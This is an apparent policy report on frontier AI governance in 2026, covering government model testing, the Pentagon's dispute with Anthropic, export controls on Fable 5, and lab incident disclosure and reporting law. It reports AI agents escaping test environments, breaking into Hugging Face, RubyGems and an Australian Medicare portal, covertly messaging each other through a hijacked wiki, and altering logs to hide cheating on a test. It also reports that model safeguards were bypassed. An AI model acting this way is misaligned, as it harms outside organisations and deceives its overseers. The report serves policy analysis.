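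Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposes an international forum led by the United States and comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The forum would certify countries and companies, and those that refused its standards could lose access to frontier models and markets. Of the three plans, only his is built around an international body, though the others also want American rules to have influence abroad. The threat would work better on countries that depend on American models than on those that can build their own. The forum would not have to replace a national regulator, because OpenAI also has a plan for domestic law, which Fatima Faisal Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines provision by provision.

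Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a standards body that the industry pays for and the federal government oversees. Axios compares it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American brokers fund and must join if they deal with the public. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. That supervision mattered in 1996, when the commission censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to act while dealers on the Nasdaq stock market coordinated prices at customers' expense.

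Of the three, Hassabis's body would be most like INPO with the NRC behind it, and it could pay for the experts that a government agency struggles to hire. But its reviews would start as voluntary and might become compulsory later. Until they did, a lab could decline a review or ignore a bad one, as a chemical company could ignore the codes of Responsible Care. A law that fixed in advance when reviews become compulsory would remove much of that weakness, because labs would know they could not wait the scheme out.

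## How have governments treated frontier labs so far?

Since 2024, the American and British governments have tested frontier models under agreements with the labs. The American government also took drastic action against Anthropic twice in 2026, in February over a military contract and in June over a weakness in a new model. A lab deciding how much to tell officials can consider both the testing agreements and the actions against Anthropic.

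### Testing by agreement

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the American testing centre, now called CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. That autumn the centre and the UK's AISI jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured its abilities in biology, hacking and software development. They also tried to get answers that its safeguards should have blocked, and routinely succeeded. They published their methods and results.

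Publication has since become rarer in the United States. The public has seen the results of only a few of CAISI's more than 40 assessments. According to ABC News, Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing. ABC contrasts the centre's work with government crash tests of cars, where the road safety agency shares its data with the public and uses it to set national standards. An unpublished model test can still help a lab fix a fault, but outsiders can't tell whether the lab fixed it.

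Official tests can also reveal how models behave, so officials don't have to rely on a lab's own account. In July 2026, AISI's tests recorded models from both Anthropic and OpenAI taking actions without permission. But testers see only the models that labs give them, under conditions the testers set up, and a model may behave differently during a lab's own work.

A lab can refuse or delay testing without breaking any law. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before giving AISI access to it. Sixty British politicians later accused the company of breaking a safety pledge, but no official could impose a penalty.

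The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued for statutory powers to demand access to models in July 2026, while a UK minister defended voluntary access. The best reason for statutory powers is that labs' goodwill is least reliable when testing matters most, such as when a lab is rushing to beat a rival or suspects that testers will find something bad. These powers would also let officials choose when to test, which they can't do if a lab hands over a model a few days before its launch.

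There are also good reasons to keep access voluntary. Labs have given testers versions of models with weaker safeguards, and testers benefit from talking to the engineers who built them. A company responding to a legal demand may hand over only what the law requires and communicate through its lawyers. The leading labs are mostly American, so they could respond to a demanding British law by releasing their models later in Britain.

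A government could keep its testing agreements with frontier labs and hold a legal power in reserve for labs that refuse. Earnhart and Glicksman's survey of American chemical plants suggests this is workable, since almost all the plants described their relationship with regulators as cooperative even though the regulators could fine them. It is less certain that testers would keep their informal access, because no government has yet added such a power to an existing testing agreement with a frontier lab.

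### What the American centre can afford

The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, while Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* puts it at $15 million. Axios also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the centre needs $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under President Trump's AI action plan. Both budget figures are less than a fifth of that estimate, while AISI's budget is close to it.

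More money would not immediately produce more experts. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios that less than 1% of people with doctorates in AI go into government. The centre has also struggled to keep its leaders. Collin Burns's replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute now doubles as its acting director. OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

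Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that politicians could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could give it more influence and perhaps more funding. Both could happen, and even a better-funded centre would be less useful if labs and the public didn't trust its reports.

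### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The company had a top secret security clearance, which took 18 months to obtain, and in July 2025 it won an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically, because it could not see how the military used the model.

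The following facts are undisputed, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei told officials by email that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address.

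On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military's partners, or he might compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the military could not do without it.

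Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". As evidence of hostility, he cited the company's public statements and its insistence on terms stricter than the law. He also said its leadership had questioned Claude's use in a military operation and wanted a role in approving operations. He later said this last claim referred to a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic had suggested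 that officials could call it to ask for exceptions to its limits.

Part of this argument is reasonable. Commanders can't plan around a tool if they fear that its supplier will object in the middle of a war, and the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier. Anthropic accepted this, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the switch. It objected to the much wider ban, which would have stopped military contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to defence.

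### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws.

| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| **Law at issue** | A military purchasing law on supply chain risks | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **Early ruling** | 26 March: blocked the government's actions for the time being | 8 April: refused to block the designation |
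| **Main ruling** | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

In August Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. She noted that the contract limits had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon recording a supply chain concern. After Anthropic showed that it could not reach or alter a model once the military had installed it, the government stopped relying on the claim that it could and argued instead that the company might sabotage a future version. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque.

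Michael's emails also hurt his case. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract. Lin thought this made little sense if Michael believed that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat.

Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by lawful means. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal. It had already appealed her March order, but both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled. The Pentagon kept classifying Anthropic as a supply chain risk after the August ruling, according to a machine-written summary, OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026). The Pentagon was presumably relying on its designation under the 2018 law, which was not part of Lin's case.

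The Washington judges were more willing to accept the Pentagon's assessment of the risk. In April they had weighed possible financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing military technology during a war. In September the majority held that Hegseth had complied with both the 2018 law and the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

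On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

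The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling allows more kinds of conduct to count as a supply chain risk, which leaves contractors with more uncertainty. Unless the full court changes the outcome, a lab that sells to the Pentagon has to allow for that uncertainty.

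### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had scheduled the release of Fable 5, a general-use version of its more powerful Mythos model, for 9 June. The conflict began on the evening of 11 June, when Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that it had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and could access capabilities that threatened national security. At least five other companies also contacted officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

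The government's letter imposing export controls arrived at about 5:30 pm on 12 June, and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 pm. The government and the lab gave Axios different accounts of the hours before that.

Administration officials said they had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused the company of a "lack of seriousness" and of dismissing the problem as isolated. In this account, the government would not have imposed the controls if Anthropic had fixed the weakness or paused access.

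Anthropic's side said it had told the government about the planned release several times and nobody had objected. Officials called the company at 1 pm on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat without giving details. After learning that export controls were coming, Amodei and his colleagues told officials that Amazon's method was fairly simple, also worked on other models and did not reveal a flaw in Fable's safety systems.

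Both accounts could be partly true, since officials may have spent hours asking for a withdrawal without explaining the threat well. Nearly everyone who described the talks did so anonymously, and both sides had reasons to make themselves look careful.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and said that the researchers had found security vulnerabilities by asking questions that ordinary defenders would ask. She also said that the government's response seemed out of proportion. Anthropic chose to show her the report, but other experts with access could check her description of its technical content.

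Her point explains why such a weakness is hard to judge. People repairing a program and people breaking into it both need to find its faults, so a safeguard that blocks every question about faults would also stop defenders from using the model. Getting past a safeguard might give an attacker a serious new ability, or only help that many other models already provide. Officials and companies had no agreed scale for telling these cases apart. One source told Axios that such a scale might have made the export controls unnecessary.

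The controls were also much broader than the reported danger. They barred allied countries and foreign nationals living in the United States, including many Anthropic employees who needed the models for their work. Some of those employees may have been among the people best placed to fix the weakness.

In a single day, the government moved up the enforcement pyramid from a first phone call to an order that took a product off the market. It skipped steps that might have worked, such as a written finding, a short deadline for a repair, or limits on the model's hacking abilities alone. It later eased the controls for trusted partners, then lifted them on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Hegseth, however, made the Pentagon's designation permanent. The law allowed a designation only if milder measures would not be enough, but Lin found nothing in the record about which milder measures the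 Pentagon had considered.

### GPT-5.6 and the missing framework

OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, negotiated with officials, and then announced a wide release. Sam Altman called the process "very productive", while the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision. So OpenAI avoided a shutdown by talking to officials before its model was widely available.

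The government's treatment of OpenAI is weak evidence that it rewards openness. Anthropic had also notified officials before its release, and an administration official told Axios that Mythos was the only model then powerful enough to count as a national security threat. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and knew which questions to expect. It also had a different history with the administration, having announced a deal with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic lost its own.

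The government might have known more about such weaknesses earlier if it had kept President Biden's requirement that companies share their safety test results, including whether users could trick models into bypassing their safeguards. President Trump scrapped that requirement, which Republicans and the industry saw as an overreach. Officials later learned about Fable's weakness from another company's phone call, two days after the planned release.

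The voluntary framework in the 2 June executive order was supposed to make the process more predictable and was due by 1 August. A White House official said the administration had met the deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). But the White House did not release the document, the measures it uses or the date companies would begin using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and in mid-October.

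The leading labs may know what the framework contains, since the industry worked on it with the administration. Smaller developers may not, and outsiders can't tell whether a lab has followed it. It is also unclear whether the framework grades weaknesses by severity, or whether a lab that reports one would get any protection from the kind of order Anthropic received.

In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to adopt mandatory safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, 2026). They also wanted agencies to test more rigorously for models that escape their test environments. That week, the Federation of American Scientists objected in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) to accepting AI's outputs on "institutional faith" rather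 than on evidence that others can verify. Publishing the framework would be an easy first step towards meeting both demands.

### What would a lab learn about candour?

There is some direct evidence that the Pentagon dispute frightened people. Anthropic told the court that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with doubts about being associated with the company. Trade associations said their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about AI's risks. These statements all came from Anthropic or its supporters in the case, and they concern business and public debate rather than confidential safety reports.

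However, Anthropic's fight with one department did not stop it from telling others about Mythos, its most dangerous model. In April, a month after the designation, it briefed senior officials at several agencies before giving anyone outside the company access to the model, and it later gave some agencies access too. Lin had blocked the government's actions by then, which may have made this easier.

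The lessons below are inferences from these events, not reports of what any lab has decided.

**Advance notice offers little protection.** Anthropic says it gave repeated notice of the release, but it still lost the model three days after the planned launch. The government could reply that giving notice of a release is different from reporting a weakness, and nobody has said that Anthropic knew about Amazon's method beforehand. The episode suggests that officials may change their minds after a release, but it doesn't show how they would treat a lab that reported a weakness in its own model.

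A lab may report a problem with its model because someone else could report it first. Cartel members confess partly because they fear that another member will, and Amazon's call creates similar pressure. A customer, investor or rival with access to a model can find a weakness and tell officials. This seems the strongest reason for a lab to report problems with a model that outsiders can use, but it would give a lab little reason to report problems with a model that exists only inside the lab.

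Whether a lab should report a weakness also depends on how officials would respond. Suppose a lab would lose 100 from a forced withdrawal. It thinks there is a 30% chance that another company will report the weakness and, if that happens, a 50% chance that officials will order a withdrawal. Its expected loss from staying silent is 15. If officials would react just as harshly to the lab's own report, its expected loss from reporting is 50. The lab should report only if it believes that officials would then be less than 15% likely to order a withdrawal.

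One anonymous source on the government's side implied after the event that prompt action by Anthropic would have prevented the export controls. Labs would have a good reason to report if they believed this, but their lawyers would want a published promise.

**Private warnings may be safer than public ones.** Amodei's emails to the Pentagon were a kind of safety warning, since he was telling a customer that the product wasn't reliable enough for a particular use. Lin found that the private talks stayed respectful, and that the threat of a designation came only after the dispute had reached the press. If she was right about the motive, a lab would learn to raise problems privately. Officials might then hear as much as before, while Congress, researchers and the public heard less. If the appeals court's view prevails, the lesson is more about the risk of refusing a military customer's terms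 than the risk of speaking publicly.

**Informal remarks can become evidence.** In his case against Anthropic, Michael used the suggestion about phone calls, made in a negotiating meeting, and an executive's question to a software supplier. Neither remark reported a safety problem, so we can't infer that officials would use such a report in the same way. But a careful lawyer would probably tell staff to say less in meetings, even when officials want to discuss a model's faults openly.

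**A lab can't be sure who will see what it tells CAISSI.** CAISSI and the bureau that enforces export controls both belong to the Commerce Department, and CAISSI's staff now also report informally to the White House. There is no evidence that testers' findings led to the June order, which followed calls from companies. Even so, a lab that shows CAISSI a weakness in its model is showing a department that can take the model off the market. The reporting system for American pilots avoids this problem by sending reports to NASA instead of the FAA.

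## What happened to labs that disclosed incidents in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. By early December the Federal Trade Commission was investigating both companies' safety practices, and the European Commission was preparing its own formal investigations, according to press reports. Other labs will want to know whether the announcements or the break-ins prompted the investigations.

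### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems, reached some internal data and obtained several credentials. At the time, OpenAI did not know that the agent was its own.

OpenAI's agents had been taking a test of hacking skills without the safeguards on the company's public models. Their attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An internal alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, which linked OpenAI's agents to the breach the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public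 on 21 July.

OpenAI disclosed the breach within about a day of recognising it, but some of its staff had seen warning signs much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first to late May, when an internal team noticed an agent reaching the internet from a test environment that should have prevented it. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the system and the tests resumed, but the people leading the response did not understand that agents had been getting online and leaving messages for each other. The attack on Hugging Face began within days.

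The company's announcement of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026) mentioned none of these warnings. It described the most capable model involved as "pre-release", but a week later OpenAI added that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. The announcement also said the agents had attacked to find the test's answers. On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, reported that the agents already knew how to produce the answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could disguise their cheating.

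OpenAI had called its first account preliminary, and it couldn't have reported what it hadn't yet worked out. Its own 37-page technical report, also from 26 August, included the missed warnings. But OpenAI asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, to study only 7 to 13 July, which left out the alerts in May and June. Forlini notes that OpenAI also did not publish the instructions its researchers had given the agents.

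### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) described three cases in which Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing its own transcripts, so its report was closer to self-disclosure than OpenAI's announcement.

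Anthropic's first account was also incomplete. On 9 September it disclosed a fourth incident, which its search of 141,000 transcripts had missed. It had since searched 481 million transcripts and found no more, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In July Anthropic had stressed a misconfiguration that connected the test environment to the internet. In September it also blamed the models, which had discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. Both explanations can be true, but they call for different fixes, since correcting the environment doesn't change how the models behave.

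Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who had permission to share confidential information. Under the agreed terms, this inquiry is much broader than the one OpenAI commissioned.

### What OpenAI disclosed later

Researchers outside OpenAI discovered that its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and written about 18,000 posts there, using it to pass messages to each other. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September. Its leadership had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, for which companies have established procedures, but it handled the wiki as misalignment,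 meaning that a model acted against its developer's intentions. OpenAI argued that AI companies "do not yet have a clear standard for how to report misalignment" and promised to publish a framework (Euronews, 2026).

Two other cases became public around the same time. In May OpenAI's agents had flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. In June an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this only in September, according to Information Age's November article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from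 May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

| Incident | When it happened | How it became known | Did the lab tell the EU AI Office? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | May | Public by September | No |
| German wiki | Spring | Outside researchers found it; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Yes, on an undisclosed date |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | The government learned of it in September | OpenAI has not said |
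| Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July; OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July | Yes, before OpenAI's announcement |
| Anthropic's first three | Before 30 July | Anthropic announced them | Yes, before the announcement |

OpenAI was quickest to disclose the breach that its victim had already made public. This fits the earlier finding that firms report violations they expect someone to discover anyway. But the delays in the other cases don't prove that OpenAI hid them, because after July it was searching old records for incidents it had missed, and it may have learned of some only weeks or months after they happened. OpenAI has said when its staff first recognised the incident only for Hugging Face, so we can't tell slow detection from slow reporting in the other cases.

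### Did American law require a report?

California's transparency act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act (not yet in force) and Illinois's SB 315 all give the same definition of the "critical safety incidents" that frontier developers must report, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. It covers four kinds of event:

- the theft of a frontier model's weights, if this causes death or bodily injury;
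- the loss of control of a frontier model, if this causes death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and did not happen in a test designed to provoke the deception.

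The agents at Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so the breach was reportable only if it counted as deception.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The August reports largely answered this. METR and Redwood found that agents had put a lot of work into altering the logs of their own actions and had evaded automated security checks at both companies. However, the agents altered the logs mainly to fool the test's scoring system, which OpenAI's lawyers could argue is not part of the company's "controls or monitoring". The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, since this test measured hacking ability and was not designed to provoke deception.

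Arnold and Llerena thought the requirement of increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest to satisfy. A developer could argue that a break-in with limited damage is far from a disaster that kills 50 people. OpenAI later made that argument harder for itself by calling the breach a "warning shot" and writing that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. But a lab has to decide whether to report before it has finished investigating, and a definition that depends on the investigation's results lets it delay the report.

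California's duty also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that public data do not show whether the research prototype reached that threshold.

Even if the law applied, California could not have learned much from the required report. A developer has to give only the date, why the incident qualifies, whether it involved a model in internal use, and a "short and plain" description. The state's Office of Emergency Services has no power under the act to require an investigation or a follow-up. Californians learned far more from OpenAI's public report than their government could have demanded, although OpenAI chose its timing and contents. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws would not have covered the incidents at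 all.

### What European law required

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for AI products such as medical software and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. LawAI points out that "property" here seems to mean physical objects, so a hack of a company might not count under the literal wording.

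The Commission has tried to close this gap by stating in its guidelines that serious cybersecurity breaches count too. The EU's code of practice also counts them. Labs can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the act, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The shortest deadline is two days, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades labs' safety practices. The lab must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, but it doesn't protect the lab from a fine.

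OpenAI easily met the five-day deadline for the Hugging Face breach if the period began on 20 July, when it identified the agents as its own. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes officials as saying that both companies told the Commission about their incidents before going public. The wiki incident is harder to classify because the agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm there, so neither deadline clearly applied. OpenAI eventually filed a report about it, but the Commission would not say when.

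RubyGems is the clearest case of a lab failing to report an incident. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report that the act required. LawAI is more cautious and suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may partly explain the omission.

#### The research exemption

Much of that uncertainty concerns Article 2(8) of the act, which exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach therefore probably falls outside the act's reporting rules. OpenAI's correction of 28 July matters here because a "pre-release" model, unlike a research prototype, is on its way to the market.

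The Commission disagrees, at least in general terms. It told Soares that developers' duties to reduce serious risks apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on what the AI Office can do while a lab is only testing a model, because the act is product legislation and depends on concepts such as "placing on the market".

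LawAI offers a narrower argument that avoids much of this dispute. Some of the agents at Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, two days before the agents compromised Hugging Face's servers. The duty to report covers incidents that a model leads to "directly or indirectly", so GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the breach could be enough to trigger it. The report would then have to describe the research prototype too, because it would be incomplete without the main cause of the breach. This argument would not apply to a breach that involved only unreleased models, and labs often use their most capable models internally before releasing them.

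No court has ruled on the exemption, so each lab can choose the reading that suits it. OpenAI reported two incidents to the AI Office and left out at least one other.

### How officials responded

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, members of Congress introduced two bills on powerful AI systems, and the sponsors of one cited the breach, according to the Darden School of Business's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent it a subpoena.

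The European Commission began more gently. At the end of July its officials said they were in contact with both labs, expected more information from them, and would see whether they needed to follow up formally. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that by 26 August, soon after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Some requests concerned only missing summaries of training data, while the questions about security went to a smaller group that the Commission did not name. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said she had left out some developers because officials had already been in close dialogue with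 them. Talking to the Commission may have spared some companies a formal request at that stage.

The Commission took a harder line after the revelations about the wiki and Anthropic's fourth incident. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that AI companies should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes this threat as new in connection with specific incidents.

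In October Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about their incidents, and that the office had found these insufficient and sent formal requests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report and notes that the requests covered matters such as whether models run in environments they can't escape. The requests moved the AI Office up one step on the enforcement pyramid. They give officials more leverage than a conversation, because a company that doesn't answer, or gives incomplete or misleading answers, can be fined (Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

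On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. According to Stanciuc, the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the labs' replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, so the research exemption will probably be central to any case.

The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI became public on 30 September, when the Washington Post reported it. The agency has not disclosed the scope, and an inquiry doesn't mean that it will accuse either company of wrongdoing, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator launches broad investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI over AI safety* (2026).

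### Did disclosure bring on the investigations?

The case that disclosure hurt a lab is strongest for Anthropic. It searched its own records, found break-ins that it could have kept quiet about, and told the Commission and the public. By December it faced the same two inquiries as OpenAI, whose breach Hugging Face had already announced. Other labs could conclude that Anthropic would have been safer not to look. Tim Laseter of the Darden School of Business warns that rules that unintentionally discourage voluntary reporting could leave government and industry less informed.

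On the other hand, several facts suggest that the break-ins and the gaps in the labs' accounts mattered more:

- Hugging Face had announced its breach before OpenAI did, so officials would probably have investigated even if OpenAI had stayed silent.
- The AI Office did not send its formal requests until it had seen the labs' documents and, reportedly, found them insufficient.
- The Commission learned after OpenAI's July briefing about the missed warnings, the wiki and RubyGems.
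- Neither company had paid a fine or lost a model over the break-ins by early December, so "punishment" so far means questions, legal bills and bad publicity.

The second explanation fits the order of events better for OpenAI, but the case is less clear for Anthropic. Anthropic's first account missed an incident and later changed, but this looks like an honest error. Nobody has published what the AI Office thought was missing from Anthropic's documents, and Euronews's report is the only public source for the claim that they fell short.

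Google announced on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a test, much like the incident Anthropic disclosed in July. Meta's models had also been involved in a hacking incident. Yet reports of the FTC's investigation and the planned European ones name only OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two companies disclosed earlier, so regulators may not have reached the others yet. If Google gave the AI Office a fuller account and never faces a formal investigation, that would suggest that incomplete accounts led regulators to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic.

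The Commission's own documents would give a clearer answer. If it opens formal investigations, the charges against each lab should matter. Charging OpenAI with failing to report the RubyGems incident would penalize it for not disclosing, whereas a charge against Anthropic based entirely on facts it had volunteered would penalize disclosure, even if officials did not intend this. The requests for information would show which details were missing, and internal records would show whether the lab already had them.

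The size of any penalty could also affect whether other labs report incidents. If OpenAI paid more for the RubyGems incident, which it did not report, than for the Hugging Face incident, which it did, other labs would see that reporting had reduced the penalty. If the Commission fined it only for the Hugging Face incident, they would learn that reporting increases the risk of a fine.

The investigations' effect on labs' later behaviour will be harder to measure. Fewer reports could mean that labs have become more secretive or better at containing their agents. A better measure is the share of known incidents that outsiders discover first. If that share rises after the investigations begin, labs are probably reporting less of what they know or looking less hard for incidents.

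## What would keep reports of risk honest?

Suppose an AI agent at a frontier lab escapes its test environment, browses the internet for an hour and stops. It does no damage, and nobody outside the lab notices. The next morning an engineer finds the escape in the logs, and her managers have to decide whether to tell the government.

Officials would want to know about an agent's escape, because the next agent to get out the same way may do harm. But the lab's managers could easily hide it. Kaplow and Shavell's rule helps to show what would persuade them to report it. Under this rule, a firm reports if doing so costs less than the penalty for silence multiplied by the chance of detection.

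### What the managers would do

Suppose an agent escapes from a lab, and the law already fines labs $10 million for failing to contain their agents. An investigation would cost the lab another $5 million in lawyers, staff time and a delayed launch, so reporting the escape would cost $15 million. If the managers stay silent, there is a 2% chance that officials find out anyway, for instance through a leak.

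If the lab has no duty to report, it pays the same $15 million whether it confesses or officials catch it. If it stays silent, it pays 2% of that on average, or $0.3 million, so the managers say nothing.

If the government adds a duty to report and an $85 million fine for concealment, a lab that gets caught pays $100 million in total, but silence still costs only $2 million on average. Fines alone would work only if the total exceeded $750 million, and a fine that large would give the lab more reason to delete its logs.

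Finally, suppose the government also waives the $10 million fine for labs that report promptly, and sends in auditors who have a 25% chance of finding the escape. Reporting now costs $5 million and staying silent costs $25 million on average, so the managers report.

| Rules | Cost of reporting | Chance of discovery | Cost if discovered | Average cost of silence | What the lab does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
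| No duty to report | $15m | 2% | $15m | $0.3m | Stays silent |
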